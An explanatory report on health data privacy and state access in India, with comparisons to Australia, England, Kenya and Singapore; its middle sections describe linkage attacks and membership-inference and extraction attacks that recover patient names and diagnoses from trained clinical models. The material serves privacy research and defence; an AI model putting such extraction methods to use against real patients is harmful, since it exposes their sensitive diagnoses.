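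De-identification depends on what the organisation did to the data, while anonymity depends on whether anyone else could identify people from it. A table can therefore stop being anonymous when somebody publishes a second table whose records can be matched to it. The policy doesn't define aggregated data, which usually means totals and averages for groups.

| Form | Meena's blood test in that form |
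|---|---|
| Identified | Her name, her ABHA number, 4 March, high blood sugar |
| De-identified | Patient 7F3K, female, born 1984, Lucknow, 4 March, high blood sugar |
| Anonymised, if enough others match | Woman in her forties, Uttar Pradesh, January to March, high blood sugar |
| Aggregated | 312 of 2,000 women tested in Lucknow had high blood sugar |

Even totals can reveal private information about one person. If a clinic reports 41 patients with HIV in March and 42 in April, and only one new patient joined in between, anyone who knows who joined can work out that person's diagnosis. Statisticians therefore hide small counts and round the others.

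Clause 29 lets data holders share "anonymised or de-identified data in an aggregated form" for research, statistics, policy-making, and the development and promotion of diagnostic products. The applicant gives a name, a purpose and a contact person, and receives the data if the mission approves. The clause doesn't mention the patient's consent, which clause 28.1 requires for sharing identifiable records.

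The wording leaves two problems. If "in an aggregated form" means totals, data shared under the clause can't be used to train a model like Delphi-2M, which needs a separate history for each patient. A developer might argue that the phrase only means many patients' rows pooled in one file, and the reference to diagnostic products partly supports that reading. The stricter reading seems better, because pooling rows does not protect anyone. Anonymising is also a kind of processing under the policy (clause 4(bb)), and clause 9.1 allows processing only with consent. Taken literally, these clauses mean that a hospital needs Meena's permission to strip her name from a record, but not to share the result. The NHA could clarify both points in a sentence or two.

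In July 2022 the NHA published draft data sharing guidelines for PM-JAY, with ten days for comment. The Centre for Internet & Society (2022), an Indian research organisation, criticised a provision that would let officials collect, use and disclose anonymised data without consent, because the draft didn't explain how the data would be anonymised. The draft also proposed a "clean room", a controlled computer system where outsiders could train models on aggregated data without names. The Centre pointed out that the draft didn't say who could use the room, and that users might include AI companies and insurers. An insurer could build a model there to predict costs without identifying anybody. South Korea's public claims agency has already supplied de-identified records to private insurers.

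### Research without consent under the DPDP Act

The DPDP Act's research exemption is wider than clause 29 because it covers data with the names still attached. It applies only if nobody uses the data to take "any decision specific to a Data Principal", meaning the person the data is about (section 17(2)(b), as reproduced by the legal database Indian Kanoon). A researcher who meets this condition and the government's standards doesn't need to give notice or get consent under the Act, and patients can't use the Act to have their records erased.

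The standards are in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025). Researchers must act lawfully, use only the data they need, make reasonable efforts to keep it accurate, delete it when they have finished, protect it from breaches, and be accountable for all of this. Officials who process data to provide benefits must meet the same standards but, unlike researchers, must also tell people about the processing and give them a contact for questions. The standards don't require researchers to remove names, register the project or consult an ethics committee, though other rules on medical research may.

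The exemption takes effect in May 2027. BioSpectrum India's *Can DPDPA's Research Exemption Power Private Sector Breakthroughs?* (2025) argued that it will probably not cover private, profit-driven research without a clear public interest. The final rules, published a month later, contain no public-interest test, so a company could reasonably argue that it qualifies. Participants in ABDM would still have to follow the mission's own policy, including its consent rule.

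Suppose a hospital trains its dialysis model under the exemption, and Meena's brother Arun later agrees to let the hospital score him. The hospital can argue that it is making a decision about Arun using his own data, which he consented to share. On this view, the training records contributed only a general pattern, much as a published study of blood pressure informs a doctor's advice without the doctor needing the participants' permission.

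The opposing argument relies on the words "a Data Principal", which cover any person, not only those in the training data. The hospital did use the training records to decide about Arun, if indirectly. If it planned from the start to build a scoring tool, it could hardly claim that the records were "not to be used" for individual decisions. The argument is strongest when the hospital scores patients whose records it trained on.

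The hospital would probably win, at least for a model that reveals nothing about the people in its training data, because the condition applies to personal data and such a model arguably contains none. No court has ruled on this because the exemption isn't yet in force. If the hospital's reading is correct, the bar on individual decisions protects the people whose records trained the model but not the people it later scores. The government could fix this by adding a standard that limits models trained under the exemption to research or a named medical use, like the rule Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier proposed for Europe.

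### Finding Meena in a table without names

Suppose a hospital chain publishes a de-identified table of 240,000 patients, with a code in place of each name. A colleague of Meena's knows her age, remembers two days she took off for medical appointments, and has seen a box of tablets on her desk.

| What the colleague knows | Share of patients who fit | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 240,000 |
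| She is a woman | 1 in 2 | 120,000 |
| She was born in 1984 | 1 in 60 | 2,000 |
| She had a blood test in the first week of March | 1 in 20 | 100 |
| She saw a doctor in Delhi in the first week of May | 1 in 50 | 2 |
| She takes a particular blood pressure tablet | 1 in 10 | 0.2 |

If the facts are independent of one another, the expected number of other people who match by chance is the size of the table multiplied by each share in turn:

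*N* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ = 0.2.

If Meena is in the table, there is about an 82% chance (*e*^−0.2) that hers is the only row that fits. If it is, the colleague can use her code to find every diagnosis listed under it, including those Meena has never mentioned at work.

This is a linkage attack. It requires no hacking, and the five facts are all ordinary. The hospital could replace exact dates with months and birth years with age bands, but researchers need exact dates to study whether a drug caused a side effect. A longer history is more useful to them but easier to match. Replacing each ABHA number with a code doesn't help much, because if the hospital uses the same code in two releases, anyone who has both can join a patient's records.

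### Australia's billing records, 2016

On 1 August 2016, Australia's Department of Health published the medical and pharmacy billing records of about 2.9 million people, a tenth of the population, from 1984 to 2014 on an open government website. The department had encrypted the identity numbers of patients and doctors, removed some rare events and moved every date by up to two weeks. It left in each patient's sex and year of birth, the state, the price, and a code for each service or drug, including some that only HIV patients receive.

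Three computer scientists at the University of Melbourne worked out how the department had encrypted the doctors' numbers and reversed the encryption. They told the department in September 2016, and it took the data offline. *Health Data in an Open World* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2017) showed that patients could also be identified by linkage, without breaking any encryption. Teague began by looking for herself. The data contained 17,310 women born in her year, 59 of whom had given birth in the same two years as she had, and 23 of those lived in her state. None of their records matched her children's birthdays, so she wasn't in the sample. If she had been, the facts in a typical short online biography would have been enough to find her.

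The team then searched for well-known people, using births, operations and sports injuries mentioned in news stories and public biographies. Of 43 searches, seven found exactly one matching record each. Because the data covered one person in ten, we would expect about four of the 43 people to appear in it, so one or two of the seven matches may be coincidences. More than 55,000 mothers in the data also had a unique combination of year of birth and childbirth dates. Moving dates by up to four weeks instead of two would still leave 30,000 of them unique. A 90-day shift would leave more than 9,000 and ruin much research on pregnancy.

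The government first responded in September 2016 by announcing a criminal offence of re-identifying published government data, to apply from the day of the announcement. The bill, which never passed, would have exposed researchers who tested such data releases to prosecution, while officials who published badly protected data faced no criminal penalty.

The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), ended its investigation in March 2018 (OAIC, *Publication of MBS/PBS data*, 2018). It accepted an enforceable undertaking, a binding promise, from the department to improve how it releases data. According to iTnews' *Health breached privacy law in open data bungle*, the regulator found that the department had unintentionally broken privacy law, but called the risk of re-identifying patients "extremely low". The Melbourne team disagreed in *Stop the Open Data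 Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019) because they had already confidently re-identified several patients. By then they had also identified people in a second government dataset, released by the state of Victoria.

The regulator was perhaps right about most of the 2.9 million people, whose medical histories are not in the news. But politicians and footballers are easier to identify, as is anyone whose former partner knows when their children were born. In *MBS/PBS data publication*, the OAIC itself doubted that anybody could safely de-identify such a large and detailed set of individual records for publication.

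India's policy assigns responsibility better than the Australian bill did, because clause 29.4 holds the organisation that de-identifies the data responsible for following the mission's procedure. But clause 29.3 forbids recipients to re-identify anyone, "knowingly or unknowingly", which could discourage the kind of testing the Melbourne team did. The policy's own penalty is exclusion from ABDM (clause 35), which has no effect on a data broker who never joined.

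### What a trained model can disclose

A trained model's parameters can contain patient records, even though the file looks nothing like a table of patients. A model can fit an unusual record, especially one that appears several times in the training data, by storing the record itself, which researchers call memorisation. Someone who gives such a model the first part of a patient's record may get the rest back.

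Membership inference reveals only whether a particular person's record was in the training data. An attacker who already has the record runs it through the model and checks whether the predictions are unusually good. To judge what counts as unusual, the attacker can train models that imitate it on other data and compare their predictions for records that were and were not used in training. If the training data came only from patients at an HIV clinic, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

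Models trained on few patients are usually more vulnerable to privacy attacks because they memorise more of their training data (*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, 2026). Simple models aren't necessarily safer. According to *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026), logistic regression, one of the simplest methods used in medicine, is particularly vulnerable to attacks that reveal which groups of patients the developers used for training.

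Memorisation in health models is hard to measure because a good model can also predict a diagnosis it hasn't memorised. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested a model trained on MIMIC-IV, a collection of de-identified hospital records from Boston. They gave it part of a patient's coded history, with any codes directly related to a sensitive diagnosis removed, and measured how well it predicted that diagnosis. For infectious diseases such as HIV, the AUC was 0.55, close to chance, when the model had only basic facts such as age, and 0.74 when it had the first 50 codes.

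Some of that improvement came from ordinary medical reasoning. For example, the model predicted HIV after a very low count of a type of immune cell, as a doctor might. It also predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its simulated futures for a 48-year-old whose record mentioned little except falls. The researchers flagged this case for a further test, in which they change a personal detail such as age. If the prediction then collapses, that suggests the model has stored one person's record. Their membership test, on 10,000 records, found no statistically significant difference between patients in the training data and patients outside it.

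Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, separated memory from reasoning more cleanly. They added a random label, A or B, to the end of each of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patient records and trained a model on the labelled records. Medical knowledge can't help predict a random label, so a model that does better than chance must have memorised something. The AUC was 0.549 for patients in the training data and 0.500, or chance, for others. A model deliberately overtrained on only 1,000 patients recovered the labels almost perfectly.

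The same team also tested for a real diagnosis, depression, by giving a model without the labels just enough of each record to single out one patient. The model mentioned depression in 16.4% of its continuations for patients with depression who were in the training data, and in 16.8% for patients with depression who weren't. The model trained on 228,508 people had stored something about its patients, but the attacks couldn't reliably extract any one person's diagnosis.

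Models trained on doctors' written notes leak far more. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to diagnose patients using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven health system, with the identifiers left in. Its first-choice diagnosis was right 54.8% of the time, up from 48.6%. When given the start of each record, it reproduced 3,192 identifiers, including 901 names. In a similar model, memorisation rose sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, while accuracy kept improving until the seventh, so developers can't rely on stopping training at the most accurate point to avoid memorisation.

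Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested what a medical language model would reveal to an attacker with realistic knowledge of a patient. They trained a model on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of small American family practices, then asked it to write notes about particular patients. Given only facts such as age, marital status and job, it did no better than chance at revealing sensitive diagnoses. When it was also given the details on an appointment reminder (name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and clinic), its AUC rose to 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, where 0.5 is chance. On average, the model did much better for patients in its training data than for similar patients outside it, so it had memorised information about them.

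When the model disclosed an abortion in this test, it was right 98% of the time, but about half the patients tested had had one. The share across the training data was 7.7%, and at that rate a disclosure would be right roughly 80% of the time. The experiment was also close to a worst case, because the notes still contained names, the patients were all chosen for their sensitive diagnoses, and the model lacked the later training that chatbots receive. But the attacker it assumed could be an ordinary person, since family members and receptionists often have a patient's appointment reminder.

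Removing names before training would help, but software misses some. In 200 of the Yale outputs, people found 30 identifiers that an automatic tool had overlooked, along with 98 other sensitive details, such as family relationships and histories of drug use, that no standard list of identifiers covers. Doctors also copy old notes into new ones, so the same private sentence can appear in the training data many times. India's records mostly don't contain notes like these yet, but they will if the NHA's voice tool starts producing them from consultations.

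Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* that American and European privacy laws give little guidance on leaks of patient data through models, because these laws mainly govern how people handle data. They suggest judging a leak by how much the attacker must already know and how sensitive the disclosure is. Under India's policy, a model that can reproduce identifiable records would not count as anonymised data, so a hospital that gave such a model to a company could be sharing personal data without consent.

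### Federated learning and the IIT Kanpur platform

In federated learning, hospitals keep their records and return only updated parameters to a central server. The server averages them, giving more weight to hospitals with more patients, and sends the new version out again:

*w* = (*n*₁/*n*)*w*₁ + (*n*₂/*n*)*w*₂ + …

Here *w*₁ is a parameter from the first hospital, *n*₁ is its number of patients, and *n* is the total. If a hospital with 9,000 patients returns 0.30 and one with 1,000 returns 0.50, the new value is 0.32. The cycle repeats until the model stops improving.

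The server never receives a record, but it receives each hospital's changes to the model. A small clinic's changes may depend on only a handful of patients. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, reconstructed training images from changes of this kind. The hospitals can prevent this by adding random numbers that cancel out in the total. If one adds 7 and another subtracts 7, the server gets the correct sum but neither original value. This protects each hospital's changes, but the finished model can still memorise patient data, as any other model can.

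Federated learning also makes errors harder to find, because no developer can look across hospitals and notice that one laboratory reports blood sugar in different units. It does help small hospitals, because a joint model learns from far more people. A clinic that trained alone on 1,000 patients might produce something like the overtrained model that recovered every label.

The NHA is to operate the platform that IIT Kanpur agreed to build in 2024, so the NHA would control the finished models. It also runs PM-JAY, which gives it an interest in predicting patients' costs. A hospital that lets the platform use its records could reasonably ask for a written limit on who may run the models afterwards.

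### OpenSAFELY: sending code to the data

A secure environment is a controlled computer system where approved analysts work on records without taking them away. In many of them, analysts log in and can see the rows. OpenSAFELY, which covers most family doctors' records in England, keeps the analysts away from the rows as well. The University of Oxford and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine built it in 2020 with the two companies whose software holds the records. It works in seven steps:

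1. A researcher applies to run a named study and waits for approval.
2. The researcher describes the patients and facts needed in OpenSAFELY's own query language. The software generates dummy patients with the same structure.
3. The researcher writes the analysis and tests it on the dummy patients, on an ordinary computer.
4. The researcher submits the code. OpenSAFELY runs it inside the record companies' data centres, on records without names.
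5. The files with a row for each patient stay inside. The researcher can view only summary tables and charts, through a restricted connection.
6. The researcher hides small counts, rounds the rest and asks to release the results. Two trained checkers review them separately.
7. The approved results leave the system.

OpenSAFELY logs every job on a public website, with the project, the person who ran it, the time and the version of the code, and requires researchers to publish their code. Anyone can therefore compare what a team had permission to study with what it ran, without waiting for an insider to complain. Such a log would have shown doctors that someone was training Foresight on their patients' records.

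These restrictions haven't prevented serious research. In 2020 an OpenSAFELY team linked 10,926 Covid-19 deaths to the records of 17 million adults and published the main risk factors within months. The design rules out some good uses, such as finding a high-risk patient and phoning them, but it also stops officials and insurers from using it to score individuals. A health service that wants to offer such patients check-ups needs a separate system, with its own permission, to turn codes back into names.

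England could build OpenSAFELY because two companies hold nearly all the family doctors' records, so the same code can run in two places. ABDM's records are spread across many thousands of facilities with different software, and most couldn't run outside code safely. Starting with PM-JAY's claims would be more practical because the NHA already collects them. The "clean room" in the draft guidelines could have worked like OpenSAFELY if the NHA had added a public log and kept users from seeing individual rows.

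### Checking a model before it leaves

A checker can see that a count of three in a table is too small, but can't inspect a trained model the same way, because it may have millions of parameters that mean nothing individually. Checkers therefore have to test the model by attacking it. They keep some patients' data out of training, run membership and reconstruction attacks on both the training patients and the held-out patients, and compare the results. If the attacks work much better on the training patients, the model shouldn't leave the secure environment.

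Jim Smith and colleagues built SACRO-ML, a free toolkit for checking whether trained models leak personal data. It warns analysts during training when their settings are likely to make the model memorise people's data, and it simulates attacks on the finished model. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) tries to estimate leakage from a statistical property of the model's parameters, which could reduce the work of checking. Passing these tests is reassuring but not conclusive, because someone may develop a stronger attack after the model has left the secure environment, and copies cannot be recalled.

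Differential privacy gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack. During training, the developers limit how much any one patient can change the model and add random noise. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that for any possible outcome, with or without Meena's record,

Pr(outcome with her) ≤ *e*^ε × Pr(outcome without her),

and the same holds with the two swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. With ε = 1, an attacker who starts out thinking there is an even chance that Meena was in the training data can never become more than 73% sure. Culnane and her co-authors recommended differential privacy for published data and controlled access for researchers who need detailed records. The cost falls mostly on people with rare diseases, because noise that hides one patient among 100,000 will also hide most of what a model could learn from 50.

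When a model fails the tests, the operator can keep it inside the secure environment and let people send it questions, as long as the operator limits and records them. Someone also needs to watch for users who keep asking about named people, because the appointment-reminder experiment worked entirely by sending questions.

All these checks protect the patients whose records were used to train the model. A model that passes them can still be used to rank other people by their expected cost, and a checker looking for leaks has no reason to block its release. The operator can address this by releasing the model under a licence that names its permitted uses and forbids passing it on.

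## State access: benefits, fraud detection, policing and immigration

A licence can stop a company from passing on a health model, but it gives patients little protection from the state, which can demand records under its own laws. Officials usually want them for one of four reasons: to run a health scheme, decide who gets a benefit, detect fraud, or enforce criminal and immigration law. Meena may be glad that the government reads her discharge summary before paying her hospital, but she would probably feel differently about a police officer reading it.

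### What Indian law permits without consent

The DPDP Act allows all four kinds of access without fresh consent, under several provisions that take effect in May 2027.

| Kind of access | Example | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Running a scheme | The NHA checks Meena's discharge summary and pays the hospital | Section 7(b) |
| Deciding a benefit | A state works out whether Arun's household is poor enough for free hospital care | Section 7(b), with rule 5 and the Second Schedule |
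| Detecting fraud | Software compares one hospital's claims with those of others | Section 17(1)(c) |
| Policing, security and immigration | An officer wants a patient's address | Sections 17(1)(c) and 17(2)(a), and rules 8(3) and 23 with the Seventh Schedule |

Section 7(b) lets the state process personal data to provide a subsidy, benefit, service, certificate, licence or permit if the person has already agreed to the state's use of her data for *any* such benefit, or if the data comes from a government database that the central government has notified for this purpose. Under the first condition, Meena's consent when she applied for a PM-JAY card might also cover a decision about her food rations. Under the second, the central government could notify ABDM's identity registry.

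Under Rule 5 of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's 2025 rules, benefits include anything the government provides under an executive policy or pays for with public money, even if parliament has passed no law creating the scheme. The Second Schedule's standards, which also bind researchers, require reasonable efforts to keep the data accurate, but they do not require anyone to test a model, explain its result or hear an appeal. Someone whom a model wrongly classed as well-off could argue that the predicted income is itself inaccurate personal data. That seems a reasonable reading, but no court has considered it.

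Section 17(1)(c) applies when data is processed to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute offences. It removes the duties to get consent and give notice, and the person's right to see and correct the data. It also removes the duty to keep data accurate when using it for decisions, even though inaccurate data can lead to false accusations of fraud. The duty to keep the data secure remains. The section isn't limited to public bodies, so a company looking for fraud could also rely on it.

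Section 17(2)(a) goes much further: it lets the central government exempt named agencies from the entire Act when they act for national security, public order and a few similar purposes. The exemption also covers data that such an agency passes to the central government.

Rule 8(3) is one of two rules that help officials get data from other organisations. It requires organisations to keep personal data, and logs of how they processed it, for at least a year, so that the data is available for the purposes in the Seventh Schedule. This conflicts with the erase date in ABDM's consent artefact. If Meena lets the Delhi hospital have her blood test for one month, the hospital will have to keep it for at least another eleven. The ministry's own example is an e-book seller that must keep a customer's details for the year even if she deletes her account. The rule could also help patients, because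 Meena could use the logs to prove that somebody misused her record.

Under rule 23 the central government can require any organisation to hand over information for the same purposes, which include national security and the performance of "any function under any law". Security requests come from an officer whom the agency itself designates, and other requests come from whoever has authority under the relevant law. Neither kind needs a judge's approval, and the rule doesn't limit how many people one request may cover. If telling the patient is likely to harm national security, the government can order the organisation to keep the request secret.

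Some access without consent is unavoidable, because an investigation that needed the suspect's permission would rarely get far. Under *Puttaswamy*, the 2017 privacy judgment, the constitution still requires a state intrusion to have a basis in law, a legitimate aim and proportionate means. But a patient can challenge a request in court only if she learns about it, and ABDM's privacy policy can't help her, because it is not a statute and can't override one.

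### From one suspect to everyone

Police have traditionally sought medical records to investigate a particular person or event. Section 94 of India's criminal procedure code, in force since July 2024, lets an officer order a hospital to produce a document needed for an investigation. If a witness says that Arun was treated at a hospital for a knife wound on the night of a stabbing, the officer can order the hospital to produce his record from that night. The officer has a reason to suspect Arun before seeing any medical data, and a court can later examine the order.

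A predictive model scores everyone in the database before anyone is suspected, and the people with the highest scores become suspects although no witness has accused them. The number of suspects depends on where officials set the threshold, so an agency that hires more investigators can lower it and produce more suspects even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

Legal safeguards designed for individual cases work poorly when a model flags someone. A judge who asks why an agency wants Arun's record would learn only that he resembles people who committed fraud in the past, and Arun would have to explain a pattern that he can't see. An error in the model also harms everyone with the same combination of facts, whereas a malicious tip-off harms one person.

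Defenders of these searches reasonably argue that scoring everybody by the same rule may be fairer than relying on tip-offs, which reflect grudges, or on inspectors, who have prejudices about which neighbourhoods to visit. A computer reading an honest claim also intrudes very little if no person ever looks at it. The argument depends on what happens after the system flags a case. Having a trained person check the documents is quite different from automatically stopping a payment or cancelling a card, and the systems in Delhi, Telangana and Nairobi differ mostly on this point.

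### PM-JAY's fraud checks

Hospitals submit their PM-JAY claims through a central Transaction Management System, where automatic triggers check for known types of fraud. According to a government reply to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament, these include billing for a more expensive treatment than the patient received, presenting an outpatient visit as an admission, charging for care that was never provided, and submitting the same image or document twice. WebJosh's *AB-PMJAY employs AI anti-fraud initiative, collects ₹9.5 crore in penalty* reproduces a ministry statement that also describes AI that gives risk scores to hospitals and claims. A National Anti-Fraud Unit at the NHA works with a similar unit in each state.

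The health minister told parliament in August 2026 that the software can flag an unusual claim within 24 hours, according to Medical Dialogues' *2,359 Hospitals de-empanelled, 1,200 suspended for AB PMJAY violations*. Flagged claims get further scrutiny before the scheme pays. Officials reject claims that prove fraudulent, and can also fine the hospital, suspend it, remove it from the scheme or report it to the police.

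The fiscal case for fraud detection is easy to make. PM-JAY pays private hospitals for treatment it never sees, and patients have little reason to check the claims because they don't get a bill. India's national auditor reported in 2023 that the scheme had paid about 70 million rupees for 3,446 patients whom its software had already recorded as dead. Fraud can also injure people. In November 2024 a private hospital in Ahmedabad took 19 villagers from a free health camp for heart procedures, and two of them died. Investigators alleged that the hospital had performed unnecessary procedures to collect PM-JAY payments.

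The savings are real but modest. In 2024–25, according to the NHA annual report cited in Organiser's *AI surveillance, flying squads, audits* (2026), the scheme flagged claims worth 2.72 billion rupees and rejected 1.34 billion rupees' worth before payment. According to a 2025 ministerial reply to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, total rejections reached 356,000 claims worth 6.43 billion rupees, or about 18,000 rupees each. At that average, the 1.34 billion rupees saved in 2024–25 would pay for about 74,000 treatments.

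Another reply to the Rajya Sabha, a month earlier, gave the clearest sense of scale. Of the 66.6 million claims that the anti-fraud unit had processed, 270,000 from private hospitals (0.4%) were inadmissible because of abuse, misuse or incorrect entries, a figure that includes honest mistakes. The deterrent effect could be larger, because hospitals that expect checks may never send false claims, but unsent claims can't be counted.

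It is also hard to tell how much of the saving comes from AI, because a simple rule can find two claims with the same X-ray and officials also make surprise visits. Cumulative savings had reached only 6.76 billion rupees by 31 July 2026, about 5% more than sixteen months earlier. Growth may have been slow because hospitals became more honest or learned to avoid the triggers, or because the ministry changed how it counted. American experience is a little more encouraging. The agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance for older people, credited its predictive system with $820 million of savings in three years, though the health department's inspector general certified smaller amounts.

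These Indian totals don't measure how many flagged claims were honest. The closest figure to an error rate is the 49% of flagged claims, by value, that the scheme rejected before payment in 2024–25. The rest may have been legitimate, still under review, or fraudulent but impossible to prove.

A large share of any broad set of flags will probably be honest claims. WebJosh's ministry statement put confirmed fraud at 0.18% of admissions, and Outlook Money reports 27.4 million admissions in 2025–26. At that rate, about 49,000 admissions would be fraudulent. A hypothetical model that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones would produce about 313,000 flags, of which 39,000, or one in eight, would be correct. Undetected fraud would raise the share of correct flags. But a scheme that automatically rejected every flagged claim would mostly refuse to pay for genuine care.

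Most of the direct consequences fall on hospitals. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Update on Strengthening of PM-JAY Implementation* (August 2025) listed 1,114 removals from the scheme, 549 suspensions, and fines of 1.22 billion rupees on 1,504 hospitals. A year later the minister reported 2,359 removals and 1,200 suspensions, roughly double the earlier figures. Unlike most patients, hospitals can hire accountants and lawyers to contest a finding.

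Patients are affected indirectly. If the only participating hospital in a district loses its place, they must travel further or pay for treatment themselves. A hospital that fears rejected claims may also avoid complicated patients, whose bills look unusual. In August 2025 private hospitals in Haryana stopped treating PM-JAY patients because of unpaid bills. That dispute was mainly about late payment, but it shows that patients suffer when hospitals and the scheme disagree over money. Publishing the share of flagged claims that reviewers later approve, by state and type of treatment, would show whether the checks were slowing payment for honest hospitals.

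### Telangana's Samagra Vedika

Samagra Vedika scores households instead of hospitals. The southern state of Telangana began using the system in 2016 to combine records from about 30 government departments into a profile of each family. Officials used the profiles to find people who held a food security card, which entitles them to subsidised grain, but seemed too well-off to qualify, for example because they owned a car. The state's free hospital scheme relied on the same card, so a family that lost it could lose its health cover too.

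The departments had no common identifier for everyone, so the software compared names, addresses and other details to estimate whether two records belonged to one person. A 2024 Al Jazeera investigation reported that Bismillah Bee's family in Hyderabad lost its card after the system confused her late husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. Officials tended to trust the software over the documents people brought them.

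Al Jazeera reported that Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards for subsidised food between 2014 and 2019 and rejected about 142,000 new applications, without giving notice. Some of these decisions were made before Samagra Vedika was in use. In April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancellations in the field. By July officials had processed 205,734 requests for review and found that 15,471 of the households, or 7.5%, were eligible. The share may be different among everyone who lost a card, because families who thought they had no chance probably didn't request a review, and neither did some of the poorest. But losing subsidised food for several years is a serious harm to a family that the state later admitted was eligible.

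A shared number such as Aadhaar or the ABHA number would have prevented the confusion between the two men. This is a real argument for common identifiers, although the same number makes it easier to build profiles of everyone. Better matching also would not have helped a driver whose car was his only source of income. (A Dutch court stopped SyRI, another system that combined government records to find likely welfare fraud, in 2020.)

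Telangana could have avoided most of the harm without changing its software, by having officials review a flagged case before cancelling the ration card, as PM-JAY's officials do before rejecting a flagged claim. Instead, the state cancelled the card and left the family to discover the mistake at the ration shop and prove its poverty.

### Kenya's predicted incomes

Kenya uses a model to decide how much informal workers pay for health cover. Its Social Health Authority, created by a 2023 law, charges households 2.75% of their income, with a minimum of 300 shillings a month. Salaried workers have payslips, but most Kenyans work informally and have no official record of what they earn. The authority estimates these households' wealth through proxy means testing, which uses things an official can observe, such as housing, belongings and family size. According to KEMRI-Wellcome, a research programme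 in Kenya, the same method identifies the "indigent" households whose contributions the government pays.

*How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) reports an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, Africa Uncensored and *The Guardian*. Officials ask dozens of questions, for example about drinking water, flush toilets and bicycles, and a machine-learning model predicts income from 43 variables. The audit found that Kenya's health authority appears to overcharge more than half of poor households, while it underestimates the incomes of richer ones. iAfrica reports that the model estimated two farmers' incomes at twice what they actually earned.

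This pattern is what statistics would lead us to expect. Developers fit such a model to a survey of households whose income they know. The questions account for only part of the variation in income, a share that statisticians call *R*². For a standard regression model, the average prediction for households with a given actual income is roughly

predicted income = average income + *R*² × (actual income − average income).

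If *R*² is below 1, the model's income estimates cluster closer to the average than actual incomes do. Suppose the average income is 30,000 shillings a month and *R*² is 0.5.

| Actual income | Average prediction | Correct contribution | Contribution charged | Share of actual income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 21,000 | 330 | 578 | 4.8% |
| 30,000 | 30,000 | 825 | 825 | 2.75% |
| 60,000 | 45,000 | 1,650 | 1,238 | 2.1% |

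The law sets one rate for everybody, but in this example the poorer household pays more than twice as large a share of its income as the richer one. This can happen even if the developers made no mistake and intended no bias. They could train the model to avoid overcharging the poor, but it would then undercharge many other people and the scheme would collect less. Only better information about income would remove the problem. This helps explain why, as Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues reported, consultants told the government before the launch that the model was essentially unfixable.

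The authority rejects these findings and says the tool is fair and protects low-income households (Nyambura, 2026, *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*). In a statement quoted by Nairobi Leo, it argued that governments around the world use proxy means testing, and that 54% of formally employed contributors now pay less than under the previous insurer. The 54% figure is irrelevant to the model, because formal employees pay a percentage of their known salaries. Wide use of proxy means testing isn't evidence of accuracy. The social policy researcher Stephen Kidd found that similar schemes failed to identify 82% of the intended beneficiaries in Indonesia and 90% in Rwanda, according to iAfrica. Errors of this kind are usually largest when a programme targets a very small group.

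Kenya had a good reason to try a new way of setting contributions. The old insurer charged informal workers a flat amount, which was also hard on the poor, and asking people to declare their income gives them a reason to understate it. But an error in the Kenyan model recurs with every contribution, unlike a fraud-check error that delays a payment once, and a family that can't pay loses access to insured care.

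### Police and immigration access in England, Australia and Singapore

A patient can often see that a benefits decision has gone against her, but police and immigration officers look for people who don't know about the search, so the limits have to be in place beforehand. Governments have often promised not to use health data for policing or immigration enforcement, but many of these promises were only policies that officials could change or that general police powers overrode.

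In England, the Home Office, which handles immigration, used NHS patient registrations to find people it had lost touch with. NHS Digital searched the registrations for a person's latest address and similar non-medical details. In the first eleven months of 2016, the Home Office made 8,127 requests, and NHS Digital traced 5,854 people. A formal agreement covering the practice took effect in January 2017.

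Each request named a person, which is the older, narrower form of access, and the officers didn't see diagnoses. Doctors and public health officials still warned that immigrants, including people with infectious diseases, would avoid clinics. Parliament's health committee called for the sharing to stop, and the charity Migrants' Rights Network took the government to court. In May 2018 ministers limited the sharing to people involved in serious crime, and that November they withdrew the agreement before a court had ruled. The disclosures had relied on a general legal power that parliament left in place, so a later government could negotiate a new agreement.

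Australia's original My Health Record legislation let the system's operator give records to enforcement bodies without a warrant when it reasonably believed this was necessary to investigate crimes or protect public revenue. The operator's policy was to require a court order, and it said it had never released a record to police, but this didn't reassure people during the 2018 opt-out period. In November that year, parliament made the court order a legal requirement and gave people the right to have their records permanently deleted.

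The Australian rule protects only the central store, so police can still ask a clinic or hospital for its own records under other laws. A similar rule in India would have to cover both the NHA's registry of names and addresses and every facility connected to ABDM, since the facilities hold the records. It would also have to be an Act of parliament, or an amendment to the DPDP rules, to prevail over rule 23.

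Singapore's TraceTogether shows how quickly a promise to limit data use can fail when the law doesn't support it. The app and its token recorded which users had been near each other so that health officials could trace Covid-19 contacts. Ministers promised to use the data for nothing else. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that police could obtain the data under the criminal procedure code, and the government then disclosed that police had already done so in a murder investigation. More than 70% of residents had joined by then, partly because the government planned to require the app or token at many public places.

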